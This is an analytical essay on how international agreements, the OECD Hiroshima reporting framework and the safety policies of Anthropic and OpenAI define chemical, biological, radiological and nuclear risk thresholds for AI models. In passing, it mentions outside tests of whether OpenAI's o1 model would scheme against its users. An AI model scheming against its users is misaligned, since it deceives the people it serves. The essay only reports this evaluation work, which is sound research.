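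A company could still use the schedules to flag a conversation for closer review when a question mentions a listed chemical. The mention wouldn't prove that the user wants to make a weapon, just as a listing brings a factory to the inspectors' attention without proving that it makes weapons.

The chemical convention contains numerical thresholds. Its definition of a weapons production facility excludes plants that can make less than one tonne of the relevant chemicals. It also excludes plants that produce them only as an unavoidable by-product, provided the by-product is no more than 3 per cent of the total and the plant is subject to inspection. Governments have therefore agreed on figures in this field, but for quantities that an inspector can measure at a plant. There is no comparable unit for the help that an AI model gives, and the treaties cannot supply one.

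The duty to align with international agreements still places some limits on a company's framework. A company would have trouble defending a framework that ignored an attack with an unlisted chemical, or one that treated the hostile use of toxins as something other than a biological weapon. The conventions can therefore fill in much of the hazard row of the table, but they don't set the baseline, the kind of help or the level of severity. In May 2024 the ministers planned to help set at least some of these.

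### What became of the plan for shared thresholds

In paragraph W3, the ministers stated an "ambition" only to develop proposals on thresholds and dangerous capabilities "for consideration" before the Paris summit of February 2025. The UK government announced this as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", a phrase the ministers did not use. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* (2024) observed that the ministers' statement "lacked specificity". In the same article, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, called it "vital to get international agreement" on where AI development would become unacceptably dangerous.

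The OECD did much of the visible follow-up work. It opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, and later extended the deadline to 1 October, according to the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. It also took part in an expert survey that autumn. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part, giving their views on 98 statements about AI thresholds in general (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*).

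The experts mostly agreed that a good threshold should be verifiable by outsiders, enforceable by governments and backed by reasons, and that neither companies nor governments should set it alone. They disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold and how many levels there should be, and some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool. The researchers warn that the questionnaire may have implied that thresholds were desirable. When they published in August 2025, six months after the Paris deadline, they wrote that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

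The ministers' plan was discussed at the Paris summit only in a side event. The OECD held a two-hour session on thresholds with the UK's AI Safety Institute on 7 February 2025, the same day it opened its questionnaire on the Hiroshima Code. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) describes the session as an official side event and cites the ministers' ambition from Seoul. One of its two panels was titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?", so the usefulness of thresholds was still open to debate when the proposals were due.

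The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the session, explains some of the difficulty. US aviation regulators can require that failures severe enough to prevent a safe landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Participants pointed out that such a figure is hard to calculate for frontier AI because it is new, has few past incidents to learn from and serves many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. Participants also struggled to translate between a threshold for what a model can do and a threshold for how likely and how serious the harm would be.

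The OECD described an "emerging consensus" among AI developers, who often set capability thresholds for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy risks. However, this consensus came from the companies' own safety frameworks and was about which risks to cover. The session produced no proposal for governments to consider. It ended with open questions about measurement, coordination and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, and with an email address for anyone working on them.

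The final statement of the main summit, held three days later, mentioned neither thresholds nor weapons of any kind (AI Action Summit, 2025). It praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and added that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". An earlier draft had promised "clear monitoring" of progress on those commitments, according to MLex. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025), which published a draft of 30 January, had already reported that the Seoul thresholds were absent and that governments offered no roadmap for developing them. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the final statement, although the UK had co-hosted the Seoul summit.

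Companies faced little more scrutiny there than ministers did. The companies' safety frameworks were due by then, but the programme included no follow-up with the Seoul signatories, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

Politics probably explains part of this. Transformer reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction", so she had little reason to press for thresholds. But the OECD's survey and session suggest that ministers would have struggled to agree on thresholds even if the host had pressed for them, because the experts they needed had not agreed on a method.

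The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further away from the subject. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Ranjan and colleagues) describes a shift across the summits from the existential risks of frontier AI to its real-world impact. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) covers access to computing, skills, science and energy. Its security section recognizes "industry-led voluntary measures" and the need to better understand "potential security aspects". That section does not mention thresholds or chemical or biological weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and China endorsed the declaration.

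*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies at the summit made new promises to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. Neither promise concerns weapons. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Nolan that participants had discussed national security risks urgently "in the corridors" but that the official outcome did not include them.

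Governments may have continued working toward a shared threshold in private. At Seoul, ministers planned for their AI safety institutes to share test data and write common testing guidelines, and officials would have good reason not to publish details of biological tests. If governments did agree on a threshold, they did not announce it at the Paris or New Delhi summits.

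## What the OECD asks companies, and what they answer

The Hiroshima and Seoul texts set no CBRN threshold, so readers have to look for one in what companies publish. The OECD reporting framework is an obvious place to start because the G7 requested it to monitor the Hiroshima Code. In its 2025 questionnaire, the OECD asked each organisation how it defines and classifies risk, but did not mention CBRN. OpenAI answered by naming chemical and biological attacks and referring to its own safety framework.

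### The 2025 questions

In question 1a of its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the OECD asks how an organisation defines or classifies types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". The G7 used the word "unreasonable" in Action 1 of the Code without explaining it. The OECD did not explain it either, and the questionnaire has no glossary. A company that wants to show it follows the Code must therefore decide for itself what the G7 meant.

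None of the 39 questions contains the words "chemical", "biological", "radiological", "nuclear" or "weapon". The OECD did ask by name about harmful bias, copyright, privacy and cybersecurity, and it gave the labelling of AI-generated content its own section. The cybersecurity question has five parts, including one on insider threats and one on protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it). All five parts concern the company's own security, so a developer can answer them fully without considering whether its model could help someone attack others.

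The structure of the Code probably explains the gap. The OECD labelled each section of the questionnaire with the actions it covers. Bias, privacy and intellectual property are the subject of Action 11, while CBRN risks are one of seven items listed under Action 1. The OECD turned Action 1 into general questions about finding, testing and reducing risks, and left out the list.

A company can still describe its CBRN work in response to several questions. It could explain what it counts as a CBRN risk (1a), its tests (1c), its measurements and their limits (1e), and its use of outside experts (1f). Question 2b, on how test results inform action, comes closest to asking for a threshold. No question asks whom a model might help, what kind of help it might give or what the company compares it with. A developer has to volunteer those three parts of the definition, and one that has never decided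 on them can answer every question without revealing that.

The OECD does not ask companies about weapons information in training data either. Its question on improving data (2d) covers only quality and bias. Before publishing the Code, the G7 dropped a draft clause on data that could give a model harmful capabilities.

The OECD had a chance to test its wording when 20 organisations in ten countries tried out a draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. They included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists four next steps, which do not include explaining the key terms: comparing the draft with other reporting schemes, streamlining the text, building an online form and proposing a brand for participants.

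Companies in the first round told the OECD that they were still unsure after the launch whether to describe their whole organisation or particular AI systems, and whether to write as developers or deployers, according to Bogen and colleagues. Whether an answer covers the organisation or a system matters for CBRN risks because companies test particular models. An answer about company-wide practice may not show which models the company tested or how recently.

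### Version 2.0

According to the OECD's announcement (2026), version 2.0, released in May 2026, gives developers and deployers separate routes, adds a simpler form for small firms, links to a catalogue of tools, and covers new technology such as agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). None of these changes concerns CBRN or severe misuse.

The seven sections stayed the same, but some of their questions changed, and organisations now give both tick-box and written answers. These details come from *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations that want to take part.

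In June 2026, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the new questions with the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions touch on requirements in the EU rules, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, align with them strongly or partly. These figures indicate how much paperwork a company can reuse. They are less useful for comparing definitions, since a question can match an EU rule on risk assessment without naming a hazard.

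Tick-boxes make answers easier to count, but they don't necessarily help a reader judge them. Suppose two developers both tick a box saying they test for misuse. One worked with biologists for three months, and the other spent an afternoon asking its model a list of forbidden questions. They would look identical in a count of ticks, and a reader could tell them apart only if both described their tests in the written part of the answer.

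### What the OECD checks

OECD staff check eligibility, completeness and links, and leave the substance alone. The organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, according to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The OECD may ask for supporting information that it will not publish, and for extra answers between annual reports. It may also remove an organisation from its public page of participants on any of four grounds:

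- The organisation is not based in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
- It does not respond in time to a request for extra answers.
- Its conduct does not match its report, or it gave information that it did not believe to be accurate.

Only the last ground applies to what a company writes about CBRN risks. It would cover a company that falsely claimed to test for biological misuse, but not one that tested against a threshold most biologists would consider reckless, as long as its conduct matched its report. A journalist, a rival or a former employee would probably have to discover any mismatch.

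The OECD does not appear to have announced any delisting. The second ground would be the easiest to apply, because it only requires checking dates. By late November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations in the first round, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer ai21, had gone more than a year without a new report on the OECD's public list, though their old reports were still there. This does not prove that the OECD is ignoring its own rule, because the list is an archive of reports and the rule concerns a separate page of participants. Some of the nine may also have submitted reports that the OECD had not yet published.

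The warnings with the list are blunter than the earlier rules. The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before it publishes them, and it forbids companies to include confidential or other sensitive information. A developer could reasonably cite this ban as a reason to leave out the results of biological tests, since details of what a model got right might help an attacker. The ban is a weaker reason to leave out a definition, because a company can say that it compares its model with a search engine, or that it worries mainly about beginners, without telling anyone how to make a weapon.

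### OpenAI's first report

OpenAI filed its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* in April 2025, in the first round. Its answer to question 1a describes two ways of classifying risk.

The first is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. A model whose capabilities reach the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The second is OpenAI's enterprise risk framework, which covers the whole business. It sorts risks into types such as compliance, security, reputational and operational, and rates them by how likely they are and how much they could affect users, the public and OpenAI.

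The OECD asked what makes a risk unreasonable. OpenAI answered that under the enterprise framework, a risk is acceptable if it is "within tolerance" and unacceptable if it is "above tolerance". It did not say what the tolerance is, so the answer is circular. The Preparedness Framework is more informative because it attaches a consequence to each level, but a reader of the OECD report alone can't tell what a model must be able to do in biology to reach "High".

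OpenAI lists eight areas to which it pays "particular attention", including privacy, fairness and transparency. Weapons come under public safety and national security, where OpenAI gives the example of the "ability to assist with cyber or chemical and biological attacks". This is looser than the Seoul ministers' "meaningfully assist non-state actors", because OpenAI specifies neither a minimum level of help nor who receives it. Read literally, the phrase would cover a trivial hint to a government laboratory, though the company surely didn't mean that.

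OpenAI was inconsistent about which weapons it covers. In its answer on identifying risks (1b), it said it tests for "dual-use capabilities", meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses, and named chemical, biological, cybersecurity and autonomy risks. It used the full term CBRN only under 1h, on working with others, where it described its research on measuring CBRN risks as part of a body of work that had been "widely influential". The study it linked as evidence is about biological threats. OpenAI described no radiological or nuclear tests in its answers on identifying and testing for risks.

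The narrower wording matches the company's policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, one of which is "Biological and Chemical". OpenAI therefore gave two of the four CBRN fields a category of their own, which the G7 did not do, and the OECD did not ask it to explain why.

The answers on testing contain many figures and names, but few of them concern weapons. OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside red-teamers, together speaking 45 languages, had tested GPT-4o before launch, but it did not say how many were chemists or biologists. It also named as partners the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo. The findings it chose as examples concern whether its o1 model would scheme against its users or could work autonomously. It came closest to describing outside work on biology when it listed "biorisk"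 among the topics of American standards groups it contributes to.

OpenAI's examples of measurements don't measure uplift either. They include how often its systems flag a model's output, how good the output is, and how performance differs between groups of people. OpenAI acknowledged that some risks, such as reputational and ethical harm, "resist easy quantification" and that it relies on expert judgement for them. It added that a risk may be acceptable in one product and high in another. That is sensible, but it makes a definition more necessary, because readers can't check a judgement that changes with the product unless the company explains what it depends on.

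OpenAI wrote that it filters its training data to remove material that could contribute to harmful content or "information hazards", and gave sexual abuse material, hateful content and violence as examples. It argued that most effective safeguards come later, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. OpenAI did not say whether it removes detailed weapons information, which the OECD had not asked about.

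The table compares the seven-part checklist with the questions and with OpenAI's answers on identifying and testing for risks.

| Part of a definition | Nearest question in 2025 | OpenAI's answer, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | None | Company-wide practice, with GPT-4o and o1 as examples |
| Hazard or knowledge covered | 1a, on types of risk | Chemical and biological attacks, with CBRN mentioned once in connection with research |
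| Person helped | None | Not stated |
| Kind of help | None | "Ability to assist" |
| Baseline for comparison | None, although 1e asks about metrics | Not stated |
| Severity of harm | 1a, on "unreasonable" risks | "High" and "Critical" levels, which the Preparedness Framework defines |
| Who measures it, and how | 1c and 1f, on testing and outside experts | Company staff, outside red-teamers, government institutes and independent laboratories |

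OpenAI could fairly reply that it answered the OECD's questions, which did not ask for a CBRN baseline, and that repeating a long policy in a questionnaire would create two versions that might come to differ. But a company can change its policy while its OECD report stays the same. OpenAI's report and version 2 of its Preparedness Framework are both dated 15 April 2025, and the answer to question 1a does not specify a version. After another revision, someone reading that answer could easily look up "High" in the wrong version.

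### The other first-round reports

The first-round reports vary widely in length. Bogen and colleagues count 60 pages in Microsoft's, 30 in OpenAI's, 28 in Google's, 23 in Amazon's and 10 in Anthropic's. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea submitted 14 pages. Length is a poor guide to content because a short answer may link to a long policy. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, submitted 43 pages but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

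Bogen and colleagues found that developers of foundation models answered in two styles. Some wrote long reports about governance that relied heavily on their own publications and were vague about how their policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that linked to information instead of stating it. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may reveal less in such a questionnaire, even though they could reveal more. OpenAI's answers on chemical and biological risks resemble the first style.

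Telecoms operators and IT services firms described their ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews methodically but engaged little with risks specific to frontier models, according to Bogen and colleagues. First-round participants of this type include NTT, KDDI, SoftBank and TELUS. The Code asks for attention to CBRN risks only "as appropriate", so a firm that uses AI to route customer calls does not fall short by leaving them out.

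The reviewers found that most reports, across every kind of organisation, did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned to do. Companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. A sentence such as "we test for biological misuse" is therefore good evidence of the terms a company uses and what it is willing to claim in public, but weak evidence that the tests happen as described. It also can't show whether the tests would detect a dangerous model.

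The OECD's own analyses are more positive. The OECD (2025) wrote that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods", such as adversarial testing, to evaluate and reduce risks. It based that conclusion on the companies' own descriptions, which it did not verify. Its longer study, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, likewise draws on the submissions of 20 organisations.

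The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, a post about the first 19 reports, found that larger companies often focused on systemic risks, "such as societal bias or large-scale misuse", and smaller organisations on concerns specific to their sector. Help with a biological weapon would presumably count as large-scale misuse, but so would a wave of automated fraud. The OECD did not mention CBRN in the post, or report how many companies had defined any of the risks they named.

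### Who reported in 2026

The OECD has more reports under version 2.0, but a smaller share of them come from companies that build frontier AI. It published 31 reports on 2 October 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the organisations that reported again, and the Canadian developer Cohere reported for the first time. Nine of the 31 came from France, which had none in the first round. These include reports from the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelance marketplace Malt.

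Meta, xAI, Samsung and Naver are major developers that made the Seoul commitments, but none had a report on the OECD's list by late November 2026. Mistral AI, another Seoul signatory, was also not on the list, although it had pledged in May to complete version 2.0. Amazon had made the same pledge, but its only report dated from October 2025.

This is partly because the OECD redesigned the framework to attract small and medium-sized firms, and a questionnaire that a transport operator can complete will deal mostly with ordinary uses of AI. Even a perfect summary of the reports would not describe how the industry defines CBRN risk, because some of the companies whose definitions matter most have not taken part, and CBRN risk is barely relevant to many of those that have.

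The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November 2026, is the first in a series of posts based on the 31 reports. It explains that combining tick-boxes with written answers shows how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. The OECD will use reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in a longer study.

The second post, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, illustrates what the new format can do. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 (77%) reported specific practices for identifying the risks agents pose, and 16 described how they manage those risks over an agent's life. Eight (31%) described assessing the whole system, including the model and the tools, data and other software an agent can reach.

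The last figure is somewhat relevant to chatbots that can run specialised biological models. Fewer than a third of the organisations with agents described an assessment broad enough to cover this kind of combination. But the figure includes all kinds of agents, many of which only answer customers' questions, so it does not show how many of the eight considered biology.

### Whether public reporting produces a common definition

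In support of the framework, the OECD argues that comparable public reports build trust and accountability and help good practice to spread (OECD, on launching version 2.0). It made much the same case for the first version, saying in its *G7 reporting framework* that the results would "facilitate transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures". Bogen and colleagues add that public reporting can help organisations converge on shared terms, definitions and evaluations, which bears directly on CBRN.

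Convergence of this kind is plausible because a company drafting its answer to question 1a can read its rivals' answers, and its lawyers would notice if every rival mentioned biological weapons and it did not. Participants also told the OECD that the exercise helped them to coordinate between departments, compare themselves with others and clarify who was responsible for what. A firm that had never discussed CBRN risks might do so to fill in the form.

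However, companies would have to put their definitions in the reports for a common one to emerge, and OpenAI put most of its definition elsewhere. About a third of the first-round reports used links extensively. Bogen and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare companies or follow changes over time, especially when a company updates the linked page. They recommend that companies answer within the questionnaire itself, even if they have to copy and paste from their own policies. OpenAI could easily have improved its report this way, because it had already published its levels.

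The reports also differ in what they cover. Of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues reviewed, 13 covered company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of specific models, and one focused on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and the rest took a mixed or other approach. If one company describes its general policy on misuse and another describes the biological tests of a single model, a reader cannot tell whether they disagree about what counts as dangerous.

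The 2026 figures on agents suggest that the wording of the questions explains much of this. The OECD asked organisations directly about agents, so it could count the answers and identify gaps. If the 2025 questionnaire had asked about CBRN risks in the same way, developers might have ticked the fields they test for, then stated whom they worry about and what they compare their models with. Company A might have ticked all four fields and written "beginners, compared with a search engine", while Company B might have ticked only biology and written "trained scientists, compared with no tools at all". Readers could then see that the two companies were measuring different things, which is hard to work out from a statement that a company pays attention to chemical and biological attacks. The answers would not prove that either company's tests were any good.

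Under version 2.0, the OECD could put such a question to model developers alone. This would avoid a serious problem from 2025, when the OECD asked every organisation the same questions and small firms might have objected that this one had nothing to do with them.

Large developers may have less interest in making comparison easier. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports. A question about CBRN baselines would make it much easier for others to calculate a score, though it would not produce one itself.

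Pressure from readers could overcome that resistance, though few readers know the framework well yet. About half of the 110 respondents to the survey by Bogen and colleagues knew of the framework but not in any detail, although the respondents came from the AI community, which ought to know it best. The reviewers propose that governments and large customers consider the reports when they buy AI systems or choose partners. A health ministry could, for example, ask a supplier to state its CBRN threshold in its next OECD report. This would give the supplier a commercial reason to write a clear answer and the ministry a commercial reason to read it.

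## How companies define the threshold in their own safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each specify a type of user, a type of weapon and a level of help in their safety frameworks, which is more than the Seoul commitments required. At the lower of their two main levels, both companies ask whether a model substantially helps someone with basic scientific training to obtain a known chemical or biological weapon. They differ over what to compare the model with, how much harm counts and what the company must do once a model crosses the threshold. Neither has a threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons.

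These two companies are among the twelve that METR listed as having a published framework at the end of 2025. Their definitions matter because they build some of the most capable models, but other signatories may define CBRN risk quite differently.

### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic labels these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 when it assesses particular models.

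A model crosses the CB-1 threshold, which covers known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The weapon must also have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so helping someone poison one person would not count.

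CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic explains, mostly in footnotes, that the user is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading international programmes. The model must enable this team to do work from design to deployment for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

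CB-1 depends on how much a model helps a beginner, while CB-2 depends on whether it can replace a particular specialist. A model that saved a strong team months of work without replacing the specialist the team lacks would remain below CB-2.

The policy does not set a test score for either threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In October 2024, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Instead, it required an argument, based on all the evidence, that a model was far enough from the threshold. This is a sensible way to use new tests quickly, but it leaves outsiders unable to predict what Anthropic will conclude from a test result.

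Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final judgement. The company publishes its evidence and reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. It must get outside review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information. Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 does not make outside review compulsory, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for it.

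### OpenAI's levels and tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 contains the "High" and "Critical" levels that the company mentioned in its report to the OECD. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It does not replace the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still calls "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

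Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Assistance is counterfactual if the novice would not have had it with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

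A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control. It also reaches Critical if it can complete the full engineering cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat by itself when connected to tools and equipment. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 have no equivalent of this second criterion because both assume that a person is using the model.

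Within its combined biological and chemical category, OpenAI gives priority to biological tests, because biological threats could do more harm, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might therefore stay below the High threshold on the main tests. The route to the Critical threshold that involves no human also applies only to biological threats.

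The Governance Framework has three tiers for CBRN risks. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the wording of High and Critical almost exactly. Tier 1, which is new, covers models that offer minimal advantage over search engines and public information, or that give minor uplift or lower barriers to experts. OpenAI adds examples to each tier. A Tier 2 example is information that resembles what a person would get by talking to a subject expert and that a non-specialist would find hard to locate on the open internet.

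### The definitions compared

The table sets the two companies' thresholds against the seven-part checklist.

| Part of a definition | Anthropic CB-1 | Anthropic CB-2 | OpenAI High (Tier 2) | OpenAI Critical (Tier 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Anthropic's own models | Anthropic's own models | OpenAI's frontier models | OpenAI's frontier models |
| Hazard or knowledge covered | Known chemical and biological weapons | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Known biological and chemical threats | Novel threats, or regulated biological ones if the model works alone |
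| Person helped | Someone with a basic technical background | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | A novice with a basic relevant background | An expert, or nobody |
| Kind of help | Significant help to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Replacing a world-leading specialist | Meaningful help that enables the novice to create the threat | Enabling development, or doing all the work |
| Baseline for comparison | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | None stated at this level |
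| Severity of harm | "Catastrophic", with no figure | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries in one document, more than 50 deaths in the other | The same figures, with millions of deaths as a possible outcome |
| Who measures it, and how | Company staff, with the chief executive and policy officer deciding | The same | Company staff and outside experts, with an internal advisory group and company leaders deciding | The same |

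On paper, these definitions are far more complete than the Hiroshima Code or the Seoul texts. The two companies also use a similar structure, in which the lower threshold covers beginners and known weapons, and the higher one mainly covers skilled people and novel weapons.

That structure leaves out a trained scientist who wants a known weapon. A model that helps only such a person does not cross CB-1, because the user has more than a basic background, or CB-2, because the weapon is not new. OpenAI places models that lower barriers for experts in Tier 1, its lowest. The companies have a plausible reason for this, since far more people have a basic scientific education than specialist training, and specialists need less help. But the Hiroshima Code describes the risk as lowering barriers to weapons development, without specifying the user's skill level, so its description would cover the same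 model.

OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so it cannot excuse a new model because last year's model was nearly as helpful. A moving baseline can hide a large change. Suppose each new model raises beginners' success in a practice task by 20% over the model before it. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor would never see a rise of more than 20%, even though success would have more than doubled from the original baseline after four models (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.07).

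Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is also fixed, but at a date two years later than OpenAI's, so it includes the help that the best chatbots of 2023 could give. The same team using the same model would therefore show a slightly smaller gain against Anthropic's baseline than against OpenAI's. CB-1 has no stated baseline, although "significantly help" implies a comparison.

When Anthropic later decides whether to go ahead with a risky model, it may still argue that the model adds little to a danger that rivals' models already create. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic must set out how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the added risk is small.

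OpenAI sets a much lower threshold of harm for its legal duties than for its own policy. Under its policy, the Preparedness Framework, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties, sets the threshold at a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet only the second definition. But the High and Tier 2 thresholds describe the required capability in the same words, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would test for the smaller attack any differently.

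Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for catastrophic risk in general. It uses the term in its "plain meaning", for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers legal definitions in separate documents. The attack on 200 people would probably not count under that meaning.

Neither company says how many novices a model must help to reach its threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 revision, objects that OpenAI's "High" threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the hypothetical laboratory trial, five more novices in every hundred succeeded with the model than with a search engine alone, and OpenAI's wording does not settle whether that is enough to count as High.

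According to the same critique, the danger is limited, at least for models that people can use only through a company's own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably happen first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument is fair for many crimes but weaker for biological weapons, because the first serious misuse might cause an epidemic. OpenAI gives a risk category its closest attention only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so it evidently does not expect to learn from small accidents.

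### Radiological and nuclear weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 tracked CBRN threats as a single category, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy, and rated each category on a scale from low to critical. The April 2025 revision kept biological and chemical capabilities as a tracked category but moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical level.

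For this research category, OpenAI looks for a model that could meaningfully enable someone to create a radiological threat, or enable or greatly speed up work on a nuclear one, "while remaining undetected". If it found one, it would strengthen safeguards and consult the US government, but no threshold would oblige it to hold the model back.

OpenAI gave its reasons in May 2026. Much of the knowledge needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, and a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. This is a good reason for a private company not to invent its own test for nuclear risk, but a much weaker reason to leave out radiological weapons, which do not depend on fissile material or secret warhead designs. OpenAI says it is still researching both risks.

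Anthropic's wording has narrowed too. Its October 2024 thresholds covered CBRN weapons, and in March 2025 it added another for "CBRN development". The current policy has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, and it does not explain why radiological and nuclear weapons were dropped. Anthropic almost certainly removed them in its February 2026 rewrite, since the policy's list of changes indicates that the small updates of April 2026 did not affect this point.

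One part of Anthropic's current policy might still cover nuclear weapons. It sets a threshold for models that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and it lists energy and weapons development among the fields where this would be dangerous. But Anthropic currently tests for this ability only in AI research.

Both companies therefore cover the two fields that the Seoul ministers named, rather than all four in the Hiroshima Code. Nothing in their documents suggests that the ministers influenced them. They may have settled on biology and chemistry because a company can build tests in those fields without access to state secrets. The Code's phrase "as appropriate" probably allows this narrowing, but it means that a policy labelled "CBRN" may not set a threshold for each of the four fields.

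### A harmless example: the cell-culture tutor

Suppose a biology student is growing harmless cells for a class and they keep dying. The student describes the problem to an AI model, which finds the cause as often as a good human tutor would. The table shows what else a company with only this result would need to know under four definitions of the threshold.

| Definition | What the result establishes | What the company still needs to know |
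|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | The user has a basic technical background | Whether the help extends to obtaining and deploying a weapon, and whether it is "significant" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Almost nothing | Whether a strong team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI High, Preparedness Framework | The model probably helps more than the tools of 2021 did | Whether that help enables novices to create a known threat |
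| OpenAI tiers, Governance Framework | The model fits examples from both Tier 1 and Tier 2 | Whether its help with harder and more sensitive work is also like an expert's |

Under CB-1, the student is the kind of user Anthropic has in mind, but keeping cells alive is a routine skill in medicine and research. Anthropic would have to find out whether the model is as useful for the steps specific to making a weapon. It would also have to decide what "significantly" means. If a beginner with the model still fails at an essential step, good advice on all the others may not count as significant help.

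CB-2 is easier to apply here. Anthropic's test concerns expertise that only a few hundred people have, while thousands of people can teach cell culture. The result shows that the company's model is a competent teacher, but the model could still be either far below CB-2 or above it.

OpenAI's High level compares the model with the tools available in 2021. A student could then use textbooks, search engines and online forums, but a private tutor is a person and presumably not a "tool", so a model that acts as a tutor adds something real by this comparison. To establish whether it also enables a novice to create a known threat, OpenAI would need to compare people who had the model with people who had only the older tools, on safe tasks that stand in for the whole process.

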